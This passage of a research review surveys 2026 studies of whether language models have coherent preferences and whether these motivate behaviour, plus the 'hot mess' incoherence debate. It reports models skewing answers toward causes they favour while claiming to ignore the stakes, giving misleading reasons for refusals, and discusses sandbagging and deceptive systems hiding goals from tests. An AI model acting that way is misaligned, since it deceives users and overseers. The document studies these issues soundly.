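| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

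*The fit failed the team's checks for convergence.

The most common human ranking favors children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second favors doctors and executives instead. These answers come from many people, so a single ranking would be surprising. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the most common human one (a correlation of 0.68), but neither of Gemma 3 12B's main rankings clearly matches either human ranking.

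The larger estimates are rough. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is almost at the limit of five, and the method recovered up to four rankings well in simulated data but did worse with five.

Allowing several rankings can also improve predictions. The team hid all the answers for one fifth of the pairs, fitted rankings to the rest and predicted the hidden answers, repeating this until each pair had been hidden once. In most cases, several rankings predicted at least as well as one. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. They were small or absent for jokes and city populations, even though the fits assigned several rankings to most of the language models on those tasks too.

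A bigger problem is that the violations don't increase with the number of rankings. OLMo 3 7B has only one estimated ranking of half-lives, yet its excess shortfall on half-lives, with wording and order fixed, was 7.7 percentage points, among the five largest in the study. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B has one ranking and an excess of 3.3 points, while GPT-OSS 20B has nearly four rankings and an excess of 2.6. The fit could have included more rankings to account for these violations, but it didn't. Some of the inconsistency therefore seems to be neither evenly distributed noise around one ranking nor a mixture of several rankings.

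Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several rankings. For instance, a model's scores for children and pregnant women might rise and fall together from one answer to the next. The researchers also present the rankings as a description of the answers, not of a mechanism. This caution matters for models that answer without reasoning first. Given an identical prompt, such a model computes the same probabilities each time, and chance enters only when the software draws the answer, so no ranking becomes active beforehand. But in a reasoning model, the first few sentences of reasoning could commit it to one view of the question, which then decides the answer.

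### Several rankings of facts

People's values differ over whom a car should hit, so a model trained on their writing might have several rankings. But differing values can't explain several rankings of cities by population. Yet four of the seven models have an effective number of rankings above 2 on the city task, and two do on the half-life task, not counting the fit that failed to converge.

Denver is the clearest case. It is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 places it 41st in its main ranking and third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items "structured confusion". Having a single ranking doesn't mean a model knows the subject, either. They suggest that some models know so little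 about half-lives that they settle on one uninformative order.

The team attributes the multiple rankings of moral dilemmas to plural values. This may be right, but the fitted model would look the same if the cause were confusion. DeepSeek-R1 has about five rankings of moral dilemmas, four of half-lives and three of city populations, and general confusion might explain all three results. The case for plural values is stronger for Gemma 3 12B, which has one ranking on every task except the moral one.

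The case would also be stronger if researchers could predict which ranking a situation would bring out. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* comes close to this. In its test of country preferences, each of the five models ranked Global South countries higher than its average ranking of them when writing a video blog script, and lower when it had no stated task. Random error wouldn't push all five models in the same direction.

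But the setting changed answers to factual questions here too. It made a significant difference in 31% of tests on which country is more democratic or has a higher life expectancy, compared with 40% of tests on matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people. The experiment also doesn't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. A model with one set of preferences might write what it thinks suits a video blog.

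### What would a missing preference look like?

In the ladder test, a model with a preferential gap would not respond to small improvements in an option. Suppose a model has no preference between rescuing an alligator and giving someone ten minutes of happiness, and it always picks whichever comes first. If the happiness is made gradually greater, its win rate stays flat until the improvement is large enough to matter. A gap would not make the model choose the better version less often.

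The reversals that Ajayi and colleagues found are therefore poor evidence of gaps. However, the irrelevant cue might be a word that appears in one version and not in the next, in which case the win rate could fall as well as rise. Those falls should occur in different places when researchers paraphrase the versions, so a reversal that survived paraphrasing would need another explanation.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that the reversals aren't plain noise either, because the models gave nearly the same answer every time and failed most often on religion and personal freedom. Neither argument is strong. The first is limited because a model at temperature 0 repeats its answer even when the scores are almost tied. The second is limited because noise around a single ranking would also cause more reversals on subjects where neighbouring versions are close in value. The team accepts that the models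 may have been unable to tell some neighbouring versions apart.

A mixture of several consistent rankings explains the reversals even less well. If every ranking puts the better version above the worse one, the better version must beat any third statement at least as often as the worse one does. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so by the inequality for mixtures, the better version can do at most 2.7 percentage points worse against a third statement. Losing one extra trial out of 20 is already a drop of 5 points. Neighbouring versions may be harder to tell apart than the average pair, which would allow somewhat larger drops. A mixture could produce large reversals only if the wording of each version also changed which ranking was active.

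Missing preferences are hard to recognise in other tests too. A model can split its answers evenly because it values the options equally or because it has no preference that ranks them. If a model without a preference uses a rule to choose, its answers look like a firm preference.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, found rules of this kind. They gave four models an agent's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the agent would prefer. In many cases the ranking didn't settle the question, because neither bundle was better item by item. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. The questions were about someone else's preferences, but a model might fill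 gaps in its own preferences in the same way. Its answers would then be consistent, and researchers could easily mistake the rule for a preference.

### One rule can also produce cycles

A model might also follow a single fixed rule that relies on different features in different comparisons. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed gambles to reveal such a rule in people. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 in four equal steps. Someone who takes the larger prize when the chances are nearly equal, but the better chance when they clearly differ, will prefer each gamble to the next and yet prefer the last to the first.

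Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, gave gambles like these to 20 models and read the answer probabilities directly. Out of 6,000 triples, they found 222 cycles in the direction Tversky's rule predicts and 108 in the opposite direction. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) describes a more general version, in which only the features that stand out in a particular pair affect the choice. Choices can then be circular even though the weights on the features never change.

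The strength of a cycle helps distinguish this explanation from a mixture of rankings. A fixed rule can produce a cycle in which every preference is nearly certain, but in a cycle produced by a mixture of rankings, the three preferences can't all be stronger than two to one. Song and colleagues checked whether each model's choices satisfied the inequality in 30 combinations of gambles and question formats. At a temperature of 0.2, the average model passed in about 25. Gemma 3 27B passed in only five or six, so a mixture of consistent rankings can't explain its choices in most of the combinations.

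Passing is weaker evidence, because probabilities near 50% always satisfy the inequality. The average rose to 28 at a temperature of 2.0, where answers are closer to coin tosses. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), an earlier study of Llama models, found substantial evidence against a mixture in only 10 of 300 tests.

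A more direct test is to ask related questions in the same conversation. If one ranking is active throughout a conversation, the answers in it should be consistent with each other, even if they change in the next conversation. Song and colleagues did something similar in 2026 when they showed 12 models their ten most recent choices before each new one, and the models became less consistent. The average number of combinations that satisfied the mixture inequality fell from 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30, and the number without a majority cycle fell from 22.7 to 11.1.

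This counts against the idea that a ranking stays active for a whole conversation, at least in these models, which had at most 27 billion parameters and answered without reasoning. But each recorded choice was the one the model was most likely to make on that question, so the record could already have combined several rankings. A better test would have a reasoning model compare A with B, B with C and C with A in one conversation, then repeat this in many new ones. If the model has several rankings, its answers should agree within each conversation and differ between conversations. If the inconsistency comes from random error, contradictions should appear within conversations too, mostly between options of similar value. If the model has no preference, a slight improvement to one option should leave its answers unchanged.

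## Do stated preferences predict what a model does?

A model's stated preferences might predict its answers to questions about preferences but be a poor guide to its other behavior. Similarly, a dog show judge can rank fifty dogs consistently without wanting to own any of them, and the ranking predicts which dog wins the prize but says little about what the judge does after the show. A model's ranking, or a mixture of several, describes how it answers when asked to compare outcomes. The ranking is a motive only if the model also acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly when nobody is asking about them.

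The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which desiring something and judging it good are very different states, but both dispose a person to act in ways they expect to bring it about. On that view, a ranking that affected only answers to survey questions would be neither a desire nor a judgment about what is good. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) likewise examines a model's dispositions to act as well as its internal representations.

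The risk argument works only if a model's preferences motivate its actions. A model that ranked its own shutdown below every other outcome, but never acted to avoid it, would be no harder to switch off than a model without preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) make the same point about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to hide an ability. A model can't sandbag in pursuit of its own goals if its preferences don't affect its performance.

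### Offering models a reward they rank highly

One way to test whether a model's preferences motivate it is to offer it something it ranks highly and see whether its work improves. Zhou and Ackerman tried this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first asked the models forced-choice questions about saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and enacting political policies. They then used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit a utility function for each model on each subject. The functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%.

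The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on the causes of technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. For example, a winning essay in favour of replacing street parking with bike lanes might save 60 giant pandas. Zhou and Ackerman wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in the promised outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third.

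Three other models judged each pair of texts without seeing the rewards. They read each pair in both orders, could declare a tie, and decided by majority. Across 8,400 pairs, the judges preferred the text written for the highly ranked reward in 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

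This result would mean little if the models always wrote as well as they could, or if the judges couldn't recognise better writing. Zhou and Ackerman therefore used the same tasks and judges for three other comparisons. In one, they added an appeal for maximum effort to one prompt in each pair. In another, they called the model "world-class" in one prompt and "skilled" in the other. In the third, they compared a competition that would fund something harmful, such as research into bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups, with one that had no sponsor.

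| Share of decided comparisons won by | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked reward (against low-ranked) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort (against none) | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" (against "skilled") | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause (against no sponsor) | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

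The appeal for effort clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the "world-class" label did so in 10. Harmful causes made the writing worse, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. So the models could write better or worse, and the judges could tell the difference. The effect of harmful causes also shows that the competition's stakes could affect the writing.

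### How much does the null result exclude?

The rewards don't seem to have been too small to matter. Zhou and Ackerman found that bigger differences in utility didn't reliably produce bigger differences in essay quality. The models wrote no better for the chance to save 1,000 people than for a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing made no difference either.

A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's post about the study, suggested that the models might have recognised that the scenario was made up. Ackerman replied that harmful causes had changed the models' behaviour in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This is reasonable, but a mention of bioweapons might trigger a trained reaction whether or not a model treats the competition as real.

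The study also can't exclude a small effect. More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie, leaving only 3,865 with a winner. If the true win rate were at the top of the confidence interval, the highly ranked reward would have a net advantage of roughly

$$(0.536 - 0.464) \times \frac{3865}{8400} \approx 0.033$$

or about three wins in every hundred pairs. The grant abstracts contain a hint of such an effect. Those written for highly ranked rewards were about five words longer, though this difference didn't survive a correction for the number of features tested. An appeal for effort added about 14 words.

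Checks on mathematics and programming tests also found no benefit from highly ranked rewards. Ackerman explains in the post that these checks are weaker evidence because strongly worded appeals for effort had not improved scores on several of these tests either. If a model already does its best on a programming problem, an incentive cannot improve its score.

The null result holds less well where the difference in utility was largest, because the highly ranked reward did win more often there. Ackerman traced this to political policies and thinks the models were writing worse for policies they ranked very low. A nationwide ban on abortion, for example, was at or near the bottom for most of the models. Policies they ranked highly didn't improve the writing, so a low ranking may reduce effort even if a high one can't increase it. But the low-ranked policies may also resemble things that developers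 train models to avoid, and that training could cause both the low ranking and the worse writing.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether preferences affect behaviour that ordinary users would encounter. They tested five frontier models from two companies, which they didn't name. The models compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and separately ranked 36 of them. The rankings from the two methods agreed closely in all five models, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

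In new conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice closely matched their stated preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

Nobody told the models to use their own preferences, although the question about two recipients described the choice as subjective, which might have counted as permission. The close match isn't very surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions. But it matters to the user, who may receive the model's preference as advice.

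The link was much weaker when the models did tasks other than comparing recipients. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient highly, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear relationship. The effects were tiny. One model's accuracy was 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427.

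Refusals on these questions were just as mixed, with one model refusing more often when it ranked the recipient low and another when it ranked the recipient high. The reasons they gave could also be misleading. The first model was more likely to object that answering would be cheating when it ranked the recipient low, although the question was the same whoever received the money.

The team also tried harder tasks in which the models used software tools, including 16 cybersecurity challenges, and found no effect of preference. They warn that they could easily have missed a small effect, because they used only ten recipients per model and ran each combination of task and recipient five times.

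Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results. Training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of their preferences, and that influence could return in ambiguous situations or in models with less of this training. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too shallow to affect much else. The team leans towards learned associations for the behaviour they observed, in experiments that deliberately kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. The experiments can't rule out suppression, which is more worrying because a test of ordinary helpful behaviour would miss a suppressed preference.

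### Preferences that leak into answers

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Value Leakage*, a study of cases in which a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes. In one experiment, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a bet will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. The threshold is the model's median estimate when nobody mentions a bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. Averaged over nine questions like this, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the good side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

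In one run, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. The model lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it was ignoring the bet.

The giraffe experiment shows that an outcome mentioned in passing can strongly affect a model's answer. The team inferred the models' values from their behaviour and didn't ask them for a ranking, so the experiment doesn't show that stated preferences predict the effect. The bias was about as strong when the only stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked.

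Another experiment did start from stated preferences. Models rated 100 weekend activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100, and in separate conversations picked between two of them for a group of friends who wanted a completely random choice. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. It fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the current time to the microsecond, and to 0.14 when it could flip a virtual coin. The clock helped less because the model could read the time before deciding which digits favoured which activity, whereas the obvious rule for a coin is that heads means the first option.

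Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias here when they reasoned at maximum length, so a model's preferences don't always affect its choices. The ratings might also partly reflect the models' judgments of what would be good for the friends. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of those judgments and found that the models' own preferences usually predicted the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to separate completely.

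An exploratory experiment on persistence comes closest to testing motivation. A user asks the model to send 0.01 bitcoin to a recipient, but the payment tool always returns an error. The team counted how many times the model tried before giving up, and separately asked how much it would like a $10 donation to each recipient. The more a model said it would like the donation, the more times it tended to try the payment. The correlations were 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

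These correlations are based on about 16 recipients per model. At that sample size, a correlation must reach about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so only the result for Claude Opus 4.8 is clear on its own, though all three are in the same direction. The team also excluded refusals to separate persistence from willingness to start, which removed some of the strongest reactions. For instance, GPT-5.5 refused all 50 requests to send money to the Democratic National Committee.

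A model might give up early for reasons other than disliking the recipient. It might reasonably take more care with an irreversible payment to a controversial organisation, and stop to check with the user after fewer errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 tried hardest when they could choose the recipient themselves, even compared with when the team assigned them the same recipients. Having the choice therefore seems to have affected their effort, in addition to who received the money.

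### Do the results conflict?

The persistence result and the null result on writing don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments tested different models. Betley and colleagues tested the persistence of some of the strongest models then available, while Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. This difference in capability might explain the different results, but nobody has run both tests on the same models.

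The measures differ too. Because the payment always fails, the number of attempts depends only on how long the model keeps trying. The quality of an essay and success on a cybersecurity challenge depend on both effort and ability. A model could try harder on such a challenge and still fail, in which case Slama and colleagues would have recorded no difference.

The recipient is also part of the payment task, whereas the pandas have nothing to do with the essay about bike lanes. To act on a preference for pandas, a model would have to treat better writing as a means of saving them. In the giraffe experiment, the model can bring about the good outcome simply by giving a different number. This may be the most important difference, because the risk argument concerns systems that pursue outcomes indirectly, and a preference can influence a choice among answers without the model treating its work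 as a means to anything.

The results might have a common explanation if low-ranked outcomes reduce effort and high-ranked ones don't affect it. The persistence experiment can't test this because every payment has a recipient, which leaves no baseline for telling whether models try harder than usual for high-ranked recipients or give up sooner than usual for low-ranked ones. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in five older models. Encouragement, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, raised the models' stated motivation but didn't reliably improve their work, while calling a task meaningless reliably made their work worse.

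Nahum and colleagues also found that models usually chose the tasks they had said they were more motivated to do, and did somewhat better on them. The average correlation between stated motivation and overall performance was 0.33. When a commenter cited this as evidence against the null result, Ackerman replied in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* that a model's rating of a task may partly be a prediction of how well the model will do. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

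So far, stated preferences best predict behaviour that involves choosing among similar options, such as recommending a charity or picking an activity. They moderately predicted persistence in one small experiment, and they barely predict accuracy or writing quality. Even direct choices can differ from stated preferences when the setting changes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' one-off decisions with their play in strategic games. In the games, the models showed less concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than their one-off decisions implied.

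The null result on writing is good evidence that a high rank in forced-choice questions doesn't make an outcome a strong incentive for the models tested. This weakens the case for treating, say, GPT-4o's exchange rates between nationalities as goals it would work towards. But models might still have motives that these rankings wouldn't reveal, such as a strong disposition to finish whatever task they have started. The result also doesn't exclude preferences that matter only when a model can bring about an outcome directly, or only in more capable models.

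These studies also provide no positive evidence for the most dangerous kind of behaviour. Slama and colleagues didn't test for hidden goals or strategic concealment. Betley and colleagues looked for value leakage in the form of sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities, and found none in current models. A useful next experiment would combine the two designs by keeping the recipient of the failing payment the same and promising a separate reward, which the model has ranked high or low, if the payment goes through. If the reward changed how long a model kept trying, that would be much better evidence of a motive than any ranking.

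## Do more capable models fail in more consistent ways?

A system that pursues a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it keeps heading for the same outcome. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested the "hot mess" hypothesis, which says that an agent's behaviour tends to become less coherent as its intelligence increases. Sohl-Dickstein was thinking of people, who are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet but still sabotage themselves and keep changing their goals. If AI is similar, a superintelligent system is less likely to pursue one misaligned goal until it causes a disaster.

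The first evidence was a small survey of Sohl-Dickstein's scientific acquaintances, which Hägele and colleagues later reported alongside their own experiments. Four people listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the participants knew the hypothesis. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This held separately for living creatures, organisations and AI models.

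The judges mostly agreed about intelligence but differed wildly about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question had three parts. It asked how well one fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out that the first two parts favour anything with a simple purpose. A thermostat does well on them because it only has to hold a temperature, while a large company does badly even if its departments never get in each other's way. So the judges may partly have been ranking simplicity. Sohl-Dickstein raised a related worry, that people find the plans of smarter beings harder to understand and so mistake them for incoherent ones.

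Sohl-Dickstein also accepted that a less coherent agent could be more effective. For example, an agent with 100 units of ability that directs only 20% of it at its goal applies 20 units, while an agent with 10 units that directs 80% applies 8. So even if the survey's trend is real, we can't infer from it which agents could do more harm.

### Measuring errors instead of opinions

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the judges with a measurement called error incoherence, which is the variance in a model's answers divided by its total error. For a set of questions, they divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the total errors.

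A model's bias and variance can both fall while its error incoherence rises. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20. Its total error is 0.40, and its error incoherence is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. A better model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, so its total error is 0.05 and its error incoherence is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. The better model has a fifth of the variance, and it scores as more incoherent only because its squared bias fell by a larger factor.

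The programming tasks make this easier to see. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test with probability $p$, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the two add up to $1-p$. Therefore

$$\text{error incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

On a single test, error incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9 and one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1. With many tests, error incoherence depends on how the failures are spread across them. A model that passes each of ten tests 90% of the time scores 0.9. A model that always passes nine of the tests and always fails the tenth has the same overall failure rate but scores 0.

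### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The team ran the experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of them have since been overtaken. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question or task, of three kinds:

- **Multiple-choice tests.** These were MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The team also varied the example questions in the prompt, so the variance includes some sensitivity to context.
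- **Programming.** In SWE-bench, models fix real faults in software, and automated tests check the result.
- **Safety questions.** These ask, for example, how a model would respond to being disconnected.

Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that the models reasoned about for longer and on programming tasks that took more actions. In one of the most extreme cases, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

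Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared longer-than-median with shorter-than-median attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same. The programming tasks gave a similar result.

This still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A forum critic suggested that a short argument can make only one or two answers to a given question look plausible, while a long argument can justify almost any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered. A model may also reason for longer on attempts where it is already uncertain. The team's results fit this explanation fairly well. When they raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, error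 incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, whereas it should have risen if length itself were the problem.

Averaging several attempts reduces the inconsistency, as expected from statistics. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. For example, with a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.04 and the error incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average over repeated attempts at an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

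### Do larger models make more consistent errors?

The results on model size are mixed. The team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their errors were also more consistent on the easiest questions, but on the hardest ones error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, a trend the team calls noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* emphasises that Gemma 3's error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. In the Llama 3 family, it didn't rise even in the hardest group. Reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

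One possible explanation is that models vary most on tasks they can only just do. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do research, proposes this as a hypothesis. An agent far below a task's level fails every time, and an agent far above it succeeds every time. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is $p(1-p)$, which is zero at both ends and largest when the agent succeeds half the time. A larger model could therefore be more variable on a hard question because it has started to get it right sometimes. An even larger model would be less variable again.

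*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) provides some support from 11 families of frontier models. It examines how closely agents followed the sequence of tools that successful runs normally use. Agents varied least on tasks they always completed and most on tasks they completed only some of the time. On tasks they always failed, their variation fell in between, and they tended to take the same wrong path each time.

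The improvement on easy questions may occur because, once a model gets nearly all of them right, the few remaining errors are on questions it always gets wrong. Some of those questions could have a mistake in the answer key. The calculation assumes the answer keys are correct, so a model that consistently gave the true answer to such a question would appear biased.

### Training a model to be an optimiser

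The team also ran an experiment where they knew the exact goal. They wrote a simple program that steps downhill to the lowest point of a lopsided, bowl-shaped function of four variables. They then trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on 20,000 recorded runs of the program to predict each step digit by digit. The largest transformer had about 5 million parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the smallest. After training, each transformer took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and the team measured how far from the lowest point it ended up.

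Larger models got closer to the bottom, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. If this were also true of advanced AI, its remaining failures would look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

The conclusion depends on treating bias as a sign of the wrong objective. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the small models got stuck because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming at another point. A member of the team replied that the distinction was unclear, since a lack of ability can itself produce a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because more training would probably help a model that can't reach the bottom, while it might only make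 a model aiming at another point more effective.

The variance in this experiment also has a different source. It came entirely from differences between starting points, because the models ran at temperature 0 and would have taken the same path every time from the same starting point. In the other experiments, it came from repeated attempts at the same question.

Multiple-choice questions also make it hard to separate ability from objectives. Suppose a model can't tell which of four options is right. If it picks a letter at random each time, its error incoherence is 0.5 when calculated from squared errors, one of the versions the team used. But in the format used for most of the main results, the commercial models gave a probability for each option. A model that gave all four options 25% every time would have no variance, and so an error incoherence of 0. Its failure would look perfectly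 systematic, even though the only problem is that it can't tell which option is right.

### What the critics and the team disagree about

The best-known complaint is that error incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by coherence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* illustrated this with the hypothetical model described earlier, whose rare errors are almost all variance. A member of the "Hot Mess" team answered that such a model would still be safer than one whose errors are almost all bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time.

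Another commenter gave a fuller defence, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong objective should know the best way to achieve that objective and use it every time, so its failures should be consistent. If capable models fail in a different way each time, that is some evidence against the worry that training produces competence sooner than good goals. The commenter thought this was extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, but was glad that somebody had found a way to study the question.

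The defence works best where there is a single best action. Another participant pointed out that the best strategy in a game is often random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, playing each move a third of the time, and this variation is part of playing well.

The critics also objected that the paper leaves out deceptive systems, which hide a wrong goal until they can act on it. The team member replied that such a system would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about something its developers didn't want. But that bias would show up only if the system acted on its goal during the measurement. A system that behaved well during tests would answer science questions as accurately as it could. Its mistakes might well be random, so its error incoherence could be high even though its goal never changed.

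Hägele and colleagues also make a theoretical argument. They describe language models as dynamical systems, meaning systems whose state changes step by step according to a rule. Among all such systems, those that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero, which means the chance of picking one at random is zero. The paper therefore argues that we shouldn't expect AI to act as an optimiser without considerable effort. The critique replies that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet developers build them, because training doesn't choose systems at random. The team member agreed and said that this was the point, since almost every useful property takes work. If so, the argument gives no reason to think that reliable optimisation will be harder to train than good goals, and AI companies are making a considerable effort to train both.

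*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post by a critic who takes the danger of incoherence very seriously, argues that the measure lumps together failures that need different remedies:

1. An agent reads a safety instruction early in a task, and the instruction has lost its influence by the time it matters.
2. An agent never looks for information that would have warned it, even though one question or one search would have been enough.
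3. An agent has all the relevant information and makes the wrong choice because its values are faulty.

The post proposes a way to separate them. Researchers could take a failed run and repeat the warning just before the critical decision. If that didn't help, they could prompt the agent to look for more information first. Failures that persisted after both changes might come from faulty values. The post predicts that most failures in long tasks are of the first kind, but doesn't test this.

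Hägele and colleagues revised both the paper and the blog post that announced it, mainly by changing "incoherence" to "error incoherence" to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of a model's errors. A team member apologised for the blog post, which they said the team had written much more hastily than the paper. The first version had a heading that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence". The revised version makes the narrower claim that larger models don't reliably make more consistent errors, and it describes the relation between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent. It adds that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals. It still concludes that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures probably won't correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal, which goes well beyond what exam questions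 and software tests can establish.

### Do newer models fail in the same way?

Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on the models of 2026, but several teams have studied related questions. The closest are Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is $(2p-1)^2$ for a task with success rate $p$. It reflects how much the results vary, however many of them are errors, and it can move in the opposite direction from error incoherence:

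| Success rate on a task | Variance | Outcome consistency | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.9 |

A model that improves from 50% to 90% becomes more consistent by the first measure, while its errors become more incoherent by the second. The first measure is more useful to someone who relies on the agent. Rabanser and colleagues assessed overall reliability by combining consistency with robustness to small changes and the ability to predict one's own failures. They found that reliability improved only slightly over two years of model releases, even as accuracy rose. So greater capability alone doesn't seem to make agents dependable, which is roughly the practical conclusion Hägele and colleagues drew.

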